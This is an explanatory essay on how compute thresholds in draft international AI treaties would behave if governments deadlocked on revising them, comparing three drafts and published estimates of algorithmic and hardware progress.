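# Whether a deadlocked AI compute threshold should drift tighter or looser

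## Compute thresholds in a treaty, and what happens when nobody agrees to change them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which training an AI model brings a legal duty or a ban. Several advocates of an international treaty on advanced AI have built their drafts around such a threshold, and they expect governments to revise it as they reassess what developers can do with a given amount of computation. If governments fail to agree on a new figure, a written or implied rule determines what happens to the old one. This rule is the threshold's deadlock default, and it can leave the number unchanged, lower it to tighten the limit, or raise it to loosen the limit.

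### What the number counts

Developers train a model by running a vast amount of arithmetic over a body of data and using the results to adjust the model's parameters, the internal values that determine how it behaves. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. It differs from the speed of the chips, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A small cluster of chips can reach the same total as a large one by running for longer.

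*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24, on fairly optimistic assumptions about their efficiency. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

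The drafters would rather limit capability than compute. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that people learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it, when it may be too late to contain. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and his co-authors work. It wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task.) A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and outsiders can check the figure because large runs need many specialised chips, which inspectors can monitor. Compute also loosely tracks capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), notes that capabilities tend to rise with training compute, a regularity that researchers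 call scaling laws.

The word "loosely" matters because MIRI concedes that a model with good data and algorithms can beat one that used more FLOP on worse ones, and that nobody understands very well how computation after the main training phase affects performance. Two of the drafts below also count FLOP differently. One defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while the other converts everything to 16-bit operations or takes the raw count, whichever is higher, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP may not describe the same training run in both.

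### Two lines, and three drafts that use them

Most drafters set more than one threshold. The upper one is a prohibition threshold, above which nobody may train a model. The lower one is a monitoring threshold, above which a developer must declare the run, obtain approval or accept inspection. Domestic law has mostly used compute thresholds for lighter duties of the second kind. For instance, the EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a 2023 Biden executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals generally start lower, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

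The EU AI Office can revise the EU's domestic compute threshold, and the US Secretary of Commerce can revise the American one. Deadlock is unlikely in either case because one authority can act alone. A treaty has no such authority unless its parties create one, and they may well insist on keeping some control over it.

Three published drafts show the range of arrangements. The earliest and shortest is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The second is the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The third, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and shares much of its wording with the second. As of December 2026, no treaty with a compute threshold appears to be in force or under negotiation. The nearest thing is the US–China dialogue on "super intelligence",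 which has no enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition threshold | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) |
| Monitoring threshold | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
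| Who reviews or changes the numbers | Yearly conference, later an agency | Technical body, under a council of the US and China | Technical Secretariat, under a council of 15 |
| Agreement needed | Not specified | Consensus | Majority |

The two later drafts set a stricter limit on post-training, the further training of an existing model, because many powerful models are already in circulation. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and the weights of many of them are public. Their agreement lets people keep using those models but not modify them heavily. Miotti's ban is stricter on this point because it covers possession and use of systems above the threshold as well as development.

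The duties in the middle band differ too. Under Miotti's text, a developer between the two lines must show that it follows safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Scher and colleagues ask for much more. The government concerned must report the run before it starts, with the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. If the inspectors do nothing, the run cannot begin. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the developer has approval if the treaty's agency has not replied within thirty days, unless the agency has asked for more time. These last two drafts agree on the size of run that needs watching but disagree about what should happen when an authority fails to decide. The same question arises on a larger scale for the thresholds themselves.

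### Who can change the number

Miotti is the most explicit that the thresholds will change, writing in his summary of the treaty that they will need to come down as algorithms improve. The parties must meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the prohibition threshold. They must also negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would take over adjusting both thresholds and could lift the prohibition altogether if it found compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

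The treaty does not specify whether a review conference needs a majority or unanimity. It also has no provision for a conference that ends without a decision, or for an agency that the parties never manage to create. On the most natural reading, the treaty's starting values stay in force until somebody validly replaces them, so a failed review leaves the 10^24 threshold unchanged. But this is an inference, because the text does not address the question, and a government that had counted on yearly reductions could dispute it.

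Scher and colleagues fill this gap with an agreement in which a Coalition Technical Body, made up of expert staff, proposes changes through its Director-General. An Executive Council sits above it, and the Council's only initial members are the United States and China. The Council makes positive decisions by consensus, and without consensus the changes are "not adopted". Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

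The draft treaty is a little unclear about what counts as consent. One article implies that the Council must approve a change, while another implies that the technical body may make technical changes unless the Council vetoes them. Under the second reading, a new threshold would stand if neither government objected. The difference doesn't matter in a real disagreement, because one objection is enough to keep the old threshold under either reading.

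Scher and colleagues count this as a strength. They argue that because any relaxation needs consensus, the agreement can withstand short-term pressure to loosen its limits. That is true, but the same rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. A government that wants to keep the threshold at 10^24 can veto a tighter limit of 10^23 just as it can veto a looser one of 10^25. Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to a change. Two governments can act faster than fifteen when they agree, but if they disagree, either one can block any change.

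The council in the If Anyone Builds It draft is harder to block. Five of its fifteen seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten go to members elected by region. Each member has one vote, and the permanent members have no veto. The Director-General first tries for consensus. If that fails within 24 hours, the council decides by a majority of those present and voting. That is eight votes if all fifteen members vote, or six with the minimum attendance of ten. A tie counts as rejection. The United States or China could be outvoted, which makes deadlock rarer and probably makes the treaty harder for either of them to sign.

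Both of the later drafts print their thresholds in the main text for clarity, though the drafters say such details would plausibly sit elsewhere in a real treaty. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the Conference of the Parties, where every state has a vote, revises annexes on the council's recommendation, so moving the threshold to an annex might add a second body that has to agree to a change. That would still be easier than formally amending the treaty's main text, which needs acceptance by every party with no vote against.

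### The thirty-day emergency clause

Both later drafts let the Director-General change a FLOP threshold immediately, without asking the council, if inaction would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it.

To see how the clause would work, suppose the prohibition threshold is 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty's evaluators find worrying abilities in a model from a legal training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. (Both drafts allow them to test models from declared runs, partly to find out whether the thresholds need revising.) That same day, the Director-General lowers the threshold to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. For the next thirty days, every party must keep its developers below the new threshold.

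The order then lapses unless the council approves it. The agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval from both the United States and China, while the If Anyone Builds It draft requires a majority. If the order lapses, the threshold goes back to 10^24 and a run like the one that caused the alarm is lawful again, even though the evidence has not changed. A developer that expected the council to split could have postponed its run by a month.

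The clause requires a security risk from inaction, which fits lowering the threshold much better than raising it, so in practice only a tightening can take effect before the council acts. The order expires after thirty days, and neither group of drafters specified whether the Director-General may then reissue it. Scher and colleagues also leave it unclear whether a government could use its general veto to end an order early.

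After the order lapsed, the technical staff could still act. Both drafts let them pause a single training run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring turns up worrying capabilities, and the pause has no thirty-day limit. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the more cautious government's inspectors could also refuse approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. If the United States wanted a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP and China would not accept it, American inspectors could turn down every larger run, one at a time. China could do the same in return, and it is hard to imagine the agreement surviving much of that. Inspectors could not block runs below 10^22 FLOP this way, because those runs need no approval, and the two governments would have to agree to change that threshold too.

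In the two drafts that have a voting rule, the threshold stays fixed during a deadlock. The old threshold remains in place if a proposal to change it fails, and it returns if an emergency change fails to win approval.

If the parties cannot agree on a new threshold, the old one could stay where it is, fall or rise. Freezing it appears to favour neither the government that asked for a change nor the one that refused, but it allows more capable models each year, because algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability out of the same FLOP. The drafters could have written a different default. MIRI thinks that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and would rather set the limit too low than too high. A threshold that fell automatically would fit that preference, but it would move towards clusters of chips too small for inspectors to find reliably. A threshold that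 rose would avoid that problem, but it would permit larger runs every year without anyone having agreed to them.

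## What a fixed number does over time

If two governments deadlock over a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, only the number is certain to stay the same. A government that asks for a "tighter" threshold may mean a lower number, a lower capability ceiling (the most capable model anyone can train without crossing the threshold), or wider coverage, with more actors and training runs above the threshold. On the day a treaty enters into force, the difference hardly matters, because lowering the number also lowers the ceiling and widens coverage.

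Over the following years, the number stays fixed while the capability ceiling and the coverage change. Better algorithms raise the ceiling, which loosens the threshold. Computation also gets cheaper, so more actors can afford a run above 10^24 FLOP. Coverage therefore widens, and in that sense the threshold tightens.

For a monitoring threshold, coverage is the number of runs that developers have to declare. There should be no runs above a prohibition threshold, so coverage there is the number of actors who could afford a banned run and therefore need watching, and that number grows.

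### How far the capability ceiling rises

Suppose the training compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A model that took C FLOP to train at the start takes C / g^t after t years, and it becomes legal once that amount is no greater than the threshold T. So after t years, a frozen threshold permits any capability that would have required up to T × g^t FLOP at the start. To keep the capability ceiling constant, the parties would have to cut the threshold to T / g^t.

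Published estimates of g run from 3 to 60, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. For a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a deadlock of two years, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the frozen threshold permits, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Threshold that would keep the ceiling constant |
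|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 60x | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

After two years at 6x a year, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would permit the equivalent of a run well above the EU's line for systemic risk. At 60x a year, it would permit the equivalent of a run larger than the biggest known ones, which have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is below the monitoring threshold in all three draft treaties, so they would have to ban runs that developers did not have to report when the treaty began.

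### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months in the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. (Pre-training is the main phase of training, before developers refine the model.)

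This is best treated as history. The data stop in 2023 and leave out post-training. The method also treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time, which one of the paper's own authors now calls clearly false. Writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he concedes that growth could be as much as nine times slower if a critic of the paper is right. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

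The more recent estimate of 6x comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so it is hard to track progress on any one of them for long. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It then models capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

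The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6 a year.

The range around that figure runs from 1x (no drift) to 50x. Most of the uncertainty is in k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20x. Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the higher number but found no strong reason to leave it out.

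In their model, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (between 0.1 and 0.5) if training compute were held constant. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a two-year deadlock would raise the capability attainable under the threshold by roughly the gap between those two models. The actual frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. On these figures, freezing the threshold would slow progress at the frontier by a little less than half.

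The highest estimate measures how quickly other developers catch up after someone reaches a new capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses data from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Along the median line, the compute needed fell by 16x a year. An average weighted toward the scores with more data was 57x, which he rounds up to 60x.

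The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on the benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

The individual lines vary widely, though, from about 2x a year at one score to nearly 30,000x at another. Scher's full post explains why. At one score the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with much less, though nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the result, Scher left both out and got a weighted figure of 44x, with the median still at 16x. The commenter added that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and that some do better partly by reasoning for longer. Considering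 other evidence as well, Scher's best guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

The 60x row of the table therefore probably overstates what a frozen ban would permit. Developers catch up quickly partly through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't open up higher ones. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, nobody could lawfully train new larger models to distill from. Developers could still catch up quickly with the larger models that existed when the treaty began, but to go further they would need new methods of their own.

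Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also reports how fast the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a hard science test has fallen. After subtracting the gains from better hardware, the improvement is about 3.2x a year, which is slower than Epoch's best guess. It is somewhat reassuring that two such different methods give roughly similar results, but a treaty drafter could defend any figure from about 2x to 20x.

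### Whether a cap on compute would slow the drift

All these rates come from a period when developers used far more compute each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A frozen prohibition threshold would stop that growth for anyone who obeyed it, and some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress would slow too.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a decade of progress by training small language models with and without particular innovations. They measured how much more compute the models without an innovation needed to match the performance of those with it. The innovations they tested together gave less than a 10x gain. Allowing for untested ones, they put the total at less than 100x for small models. The 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues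 implies a gain of about 22,000x over the same period.

Gundlach and his co-authors argue that much of the difference comes from improvements that raise efficiency more in larger runs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at a range of sizes. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, Gundlach and his co-authors could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year from 2012.

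The progress behind that average was uneven. The switch to the first Transformers accounts for 352x of the total. The remaining gains multiply to a little under 10x, or about 1.5x a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. If the future resembles this, the ceiling under a frozen threshold would rise slowly for years and then jump when somebody found a better design. A compute cap might also delay that discovery, since an idea that helps only in large runs can look unimpressive in small ones.

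A lower threshold should drift more slowly than a higher one. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and his co-authors put algorithmic progress at perhaps 20x over a decade, or about 1.35x a year. However, 10^16 FLOP is far below any threshold in the draft treaties. The very slow rates they found for small models do not apply to a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly above the range they extrapolated to. Ho and colleagues also thought progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but had too little data to check.

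This evidence is limited. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and his co-authors ran no tests on data or post-training. Data may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in training text, and credited data with most of the gain in pre-training, though they call it naive to conclude that most AI progress in those years came from better data engineering. If better data helps small runs as much as large ones, a cap on compute would do less to slow the drift.

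Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given pre-training budget, then checked whether the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. The limits held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A frozen threshold might therefore hold the ceiling fairly steady for some skills while it rises for others, which is awkward if the dangerous skills resemble mathematics.

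Results for weaker models suggest the opposite. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach modest capability fell by as much as 8,000x over the period it covers, though algorithmic gains shared across the industry came to only 7.5x. The rest came from methods particular to one developer or one model. So progress at the frontier may depend mostly on compute, while the compute needed to match older capabilities still falls very quickly.

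Researchers would also adapt to a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stops rising soon after compute does. But it also suggests that under a lasting constraint people might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty could also restrict such research directly.

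All of this makes the lower estimates more plausible for a world under a ban, but a fixed threshold would still become looser in effect. Even if efficiency improved by only 1.5x a year, a threshold frozen for five years would end up permitting what took 7.6 times as much compute at the start.

### Cheaper computation brings more actors over the line

The hardware trend is steadier. Compute per dollar has grown by about 1.5x a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). If that continues, the hardware cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls to 1 / 1.5^t of its original level after t years.

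Scher and his co-authors estimate that a two-year run of 10^24 FLOP needed $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.5x a year, the chips for the same run would cost about $220,000 after two years and about $66,000 after five. Electricity, data and staff would add to the bill. A buyer who still spent $500,000 on chips after two years could finish the run in about eleven months.

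The total supply of chips matters as well as their price. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long an agreement to restrain AI could last, assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months. At that pace, the number of 10^24 FLOP runs that the world's chips could perform would quadruple every year. A treaty that controlled chip production would slow this growth.

Domestic thresholds are already falling behind frontier models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. The EU's AI Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

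To keep coverage steady, so that the hardware cost of crossing the line stays constant, the parties would have to raise a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to 2.25 × 10^24 after two years. To keep the capability ceiling constant while algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, they would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10^23. The two targets would then be a factor of 20 apart, and the gap grows by a factor of 4.5 every year. At the lower threshold, the chips for the smallest banned run would cost about $25,000, which is less than a single H100 cost in 2025.

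### Wider access and better performance

Cheaper hardware does not make a given training run more dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that price-performance has no effect on how much compute a given capability requires. A model just above the threshold poses the same risk as before, but more people can afford to train one. Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's AI Act confuses the cost of compute with the amount a capability requires, because it tells the Commission to take account of "increased hardware efficiency" alongside better algorithms.

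Their argument draws on earlier work by Pilz, Heim and Brown, who distinguish two effects of getting more out of each dollar of training. The access effect lets more actors reach capabilities that somebody has already achieved. The performance effect lets the actors who spend the most reach new capabilities. Better algorithms produce both effects, as does cheaper hardware when developers are free to spend the savings on larger runs.

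A prohibition threshold interferes with the performance effect. A rich company cannot buy a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so it can pull ahead only by using its 10^24 FLOP better than its rivals do. The access effect continues below the threshold. With algorithms improving at 3x a year and hardware at 1.5x, the cost of matching last year's best legal model falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. Over a long deadlock, the best legal models would become more capable, and more and more actors would be able to reach the capability levels below them.

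The access effect may well be the faster of the two. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists as a limitation that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier. This is consistent with the gap between Scher's catch-up rates and the lower estimates, although differences in method explain some of that gap.

### Why the direction of revision is not obvious

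Heim and Koessler conclude that it is "not obvious" whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and lowering it as fast as algorithms improve would keep it tied to a fixed level of capability. But a lower threshold covers startups and academics with little money, and it gives regulators more training runs to oversee. Raising the threshold reduces this burden, though Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators who raise it accept more risk.

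They treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. The risk from a given capability can change over time. AI may help defenders more than attackers, for instance in computer security, or societies may get better at coping with misuse. Either development would let the threshold fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise. The risk also depends on the number of capable and willing attackers, which could change for reasons unrelated to AI.

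They also expect a cautious regulator to raise the threshold as evidence accumulates. A regulator that starts with a low number because it does not know which models are dangerous will probably learn that some models above the threshold are harmless, and can then stop checking them.

That argument suits the thresholds Heim and Koessler have in mind, which trigger notification and testing. It also applies reasonably well to a treaty's monitoring threshold, because inspectors can examine the models that developers train between that threshold and the prohibition threshold. A prohibition threshold produces much less evidence of this kind, because nobody may train a model above it. Apart from studying models that predate the treaty, regulators have little chance to find out that a model above the threshold would have been safe.

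## The costs of a threshold that is too loose

The main argument for letting a deadlocked threshold fall is that a limit which has become too loose can do damage that no later agreement can repair. It has four steps:

1. As algorithms improve, developers become able to train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold.
2. Because these runs fall below the line, nobody reviews them before they begin.
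3. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can reliably recall it.
4. When the governments finally agree on a lower number, it comes too late to undo the mistake.

How soon a frozen threshold would let a dangerous model through is easier to dispute than what follows once one exists. Much depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help people build a model that could, or could be modified to do either. A model that only speeds up AI research would therefore count, even if it could not hurt anyone itself.

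### Capable models near the line

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expected models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and because it left a buffer against better algorithms. The buffer is thin because DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released that August, took about 5 × 10^24. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by 3x a year, developers could train the equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 below the threshold after about fifteen months, and the equivalent of gpt-oss-120B after about eighteen. At 6x a year, they would need about nine and eleven months.

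Something similar has already happened at the frontier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed frontier models at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and called covering the tier below, 10^24 to 10^25, a "very cautious approach". DeepSeek-V3 falls in that lower tier, yet it was near the state of the art in August 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 6x a year, and they checked this directly by looking for later models that matched earlier ones on less compute. The two Qwen models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* are such a pair.

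*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and warns that compute thresholds may need very frequent updating. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI, predicts that new designs and training techniques will soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

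The evidence on small models is mixed. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected scores for more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and found that the size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. But Puri measured size in parameters, and a small model trained on far more text can take as much compute to train as a large one. The result is therefore better evidence of a fall in the compute needed to run a capable model than of a fall in the compute needed to train one. The best model on the list averaged only 52%, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

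Small models can do harm. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and his simulations suggest that ten older Nvidia chips could run any of the fraud and disinformation campaigns he studied. He doubts that stricter compute limits would help much, because ordinary work such as spam detection and protein research needs more compute than any of those campaigns. The case for a falling threshold has to depend on rarer and much larger dangers, and none of these works reports a catastrophically dangerous model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP.

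Early drift also adds less danger than its calculated size implies, because a newly trained equivalent of gpt-oss-120B changes little while anyone can still download the original. A frozen threshold starts to add danger when the best model that can lawfully be trained surpasses those already in circulation. How long that takes depends on how good the circulating models are when the treaty begins.

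### A ban on research

To limit algorithmic progress, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. The ban would also cover methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. If the ban worked perfectly, a frozen threshold would keep corresponding to the same level of capability, so there would be no need to lower it.

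Governments could check compliance partly by interviewing researchers who used to work on banned topics, tracking where they work now and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate, largely from the published contributor lists for six models, that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They think the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people, but not of tens of millions.

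Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could go unnoticed. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military sites also has no good way to prove that it isn't running a secret programme there. And if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching human researchers will achieve much less.

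How much a few hidden researchers could accomplish depends on how much compute a major discovery takes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, the cap on training will slow research as well. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as the older LSTM at around 10^19 FLOP. That is a thousandth of the monitoring threshold, so a small group could have seen the advantage in a run that needed no approval.

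Using a secret discovery would be harder than making it. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist that the treaty's technical body maintains, and inspectors check the training code against it. The whitelist works well even in a deadlock, because a new technique stays off the list until the technical body adds it and no government objects.

By contrast, a new line of research that falls outside the existing categories of banned research remains legal until the technical body extends them, and either government can veto the extension. The Director-General can extend the ban alone, but only for thirty days. Two governments that cannot agree on the threshold may well disagree about extending the ban too, especially if one of them wants more capable models.

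The ban would probably slow the drift without stopping it. If it reduced algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, a model equivalent to DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the threshold after nearly three and a half years instead of fifteen months.

### A single large advance

An average rate of algorithmic progress hides sudden jumps. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 3x figure, compares 103 Transformer models with 127 others and estimates that the Transformer brought a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x, meaning that a developer without it would have needed 7.2 times as much training compute to get the same improvement. That is nearly two years of average progress from one invention, though the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 3.3x to 45.7x.

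If somebody made a discovery comparable to the Transformer during a deadlock, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would permit training equivalent to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP without the discovery, which is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B needed. At the top of the confidence interval, it would permit the equivalent of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The central estimate of 7.2x may be low. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and they put it at about 77x for the compute budgets of 2017.

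A falling default would do little to protect against such a jump. If the threshold fell by 3x a year to keep pace with average progress, it would take almost 22 months to offset a 7.2x gain, during which developers could use the new method. To guard against such a jump, before any deadlock the parties would have to set the threshold well below the level they thought dangerous. Scher and colleagues regard such jumps as a reason to ban the research itself, since they could come with little warning. They also concede that their agreement would not be robust to an entirely different approach to AI that needed far less compute.

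### Adapting to more capable models

Even if the capability ceiling rises, the danger may not rise as fast. Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to fall. Let *g* again be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Suppose better defences let society live safely with more capable models each year, so that the most capable safe model would take *a* times as much compute as the previous year's if efficiency stayed the same. The threshold should then be multiplied by *a* / *g* each year. If *g* is 3 and *a* is 1.5, it should halve every year.

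Freezing the threshold is right only if a equals g. If g is 3x a year, then every year of the deadlock, society would have to become able to cope with the equivalent of a training run three times larger than the year before. Nobody has a good estimate of a, and it probably differs from one danger to another.

Computer security is the most hopeful case, because defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws. Under the agreement they would also keep the large models that predate it, which might well be stronger than anything an attacker could lawfully train. But Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems that are not yet secured. They are more pessimistic about biological weapons, where an attack may be cheap and an adequate defence infeasible. Progress in one area does not make up for failure in another, because a single dangerous technology could be enough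 to cause a catastrophe.

Society may also adapt too slowly to rising capabilities, in which case Heim and Koessler say a threshold below the frontier could be warranted. Their argument gives the parties a reason to lower the threshold more slowly when they can point to actual defences, but it is a poor reason to leave the threshold frozen in the hope that defences will appear.

### What inspectors would see

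Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors must approve every run between 10^22 FLOP and the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training. Heim and Koessler think models beyond the current frontier are the most important to cover, because they may have unprecedented abilities that are hard to predict. By the same logic, new dangers under a ban would tend to appear first in the largest lawful runs, just below 10^24 FLOP, where inspectors are already present.

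Even after approval, inspectors would not know whether a model was going to be dangerous, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in the finished model, that is useful to know, but the model already exists.

Smaller runs could later produce the same ability. The compute needed would fall a hundredfold, from 10^24 to below 10^22 FLOP, in a little over four years if it fell 3x a year, about two and a half years at 6x, or two years at 10x. If the monitoring threshold stayed frozen, anyone with sixteen H100 chips could then train such a model in about a week without telling anybody.

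Two to four years' warning is useful to governments that can act on it. Deadlocked governments cannot lower either threshold for more than thirty days, so they could spend those years watching a known danger become easier to reproduce.

Some developers would also try to hide their training runs. Barnett worries about distributed training, in which a developer splits one large run among many clusters that are each small enough to be legal. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the FLOP threshold would do little against such a run, because the developer would already be breaking the law.

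### Why nobody can reliably recall a model

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the values learned in training. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copies exist even without theft, because developers spread many instances of the weights across different chips during training and regularly save intermediate versions.

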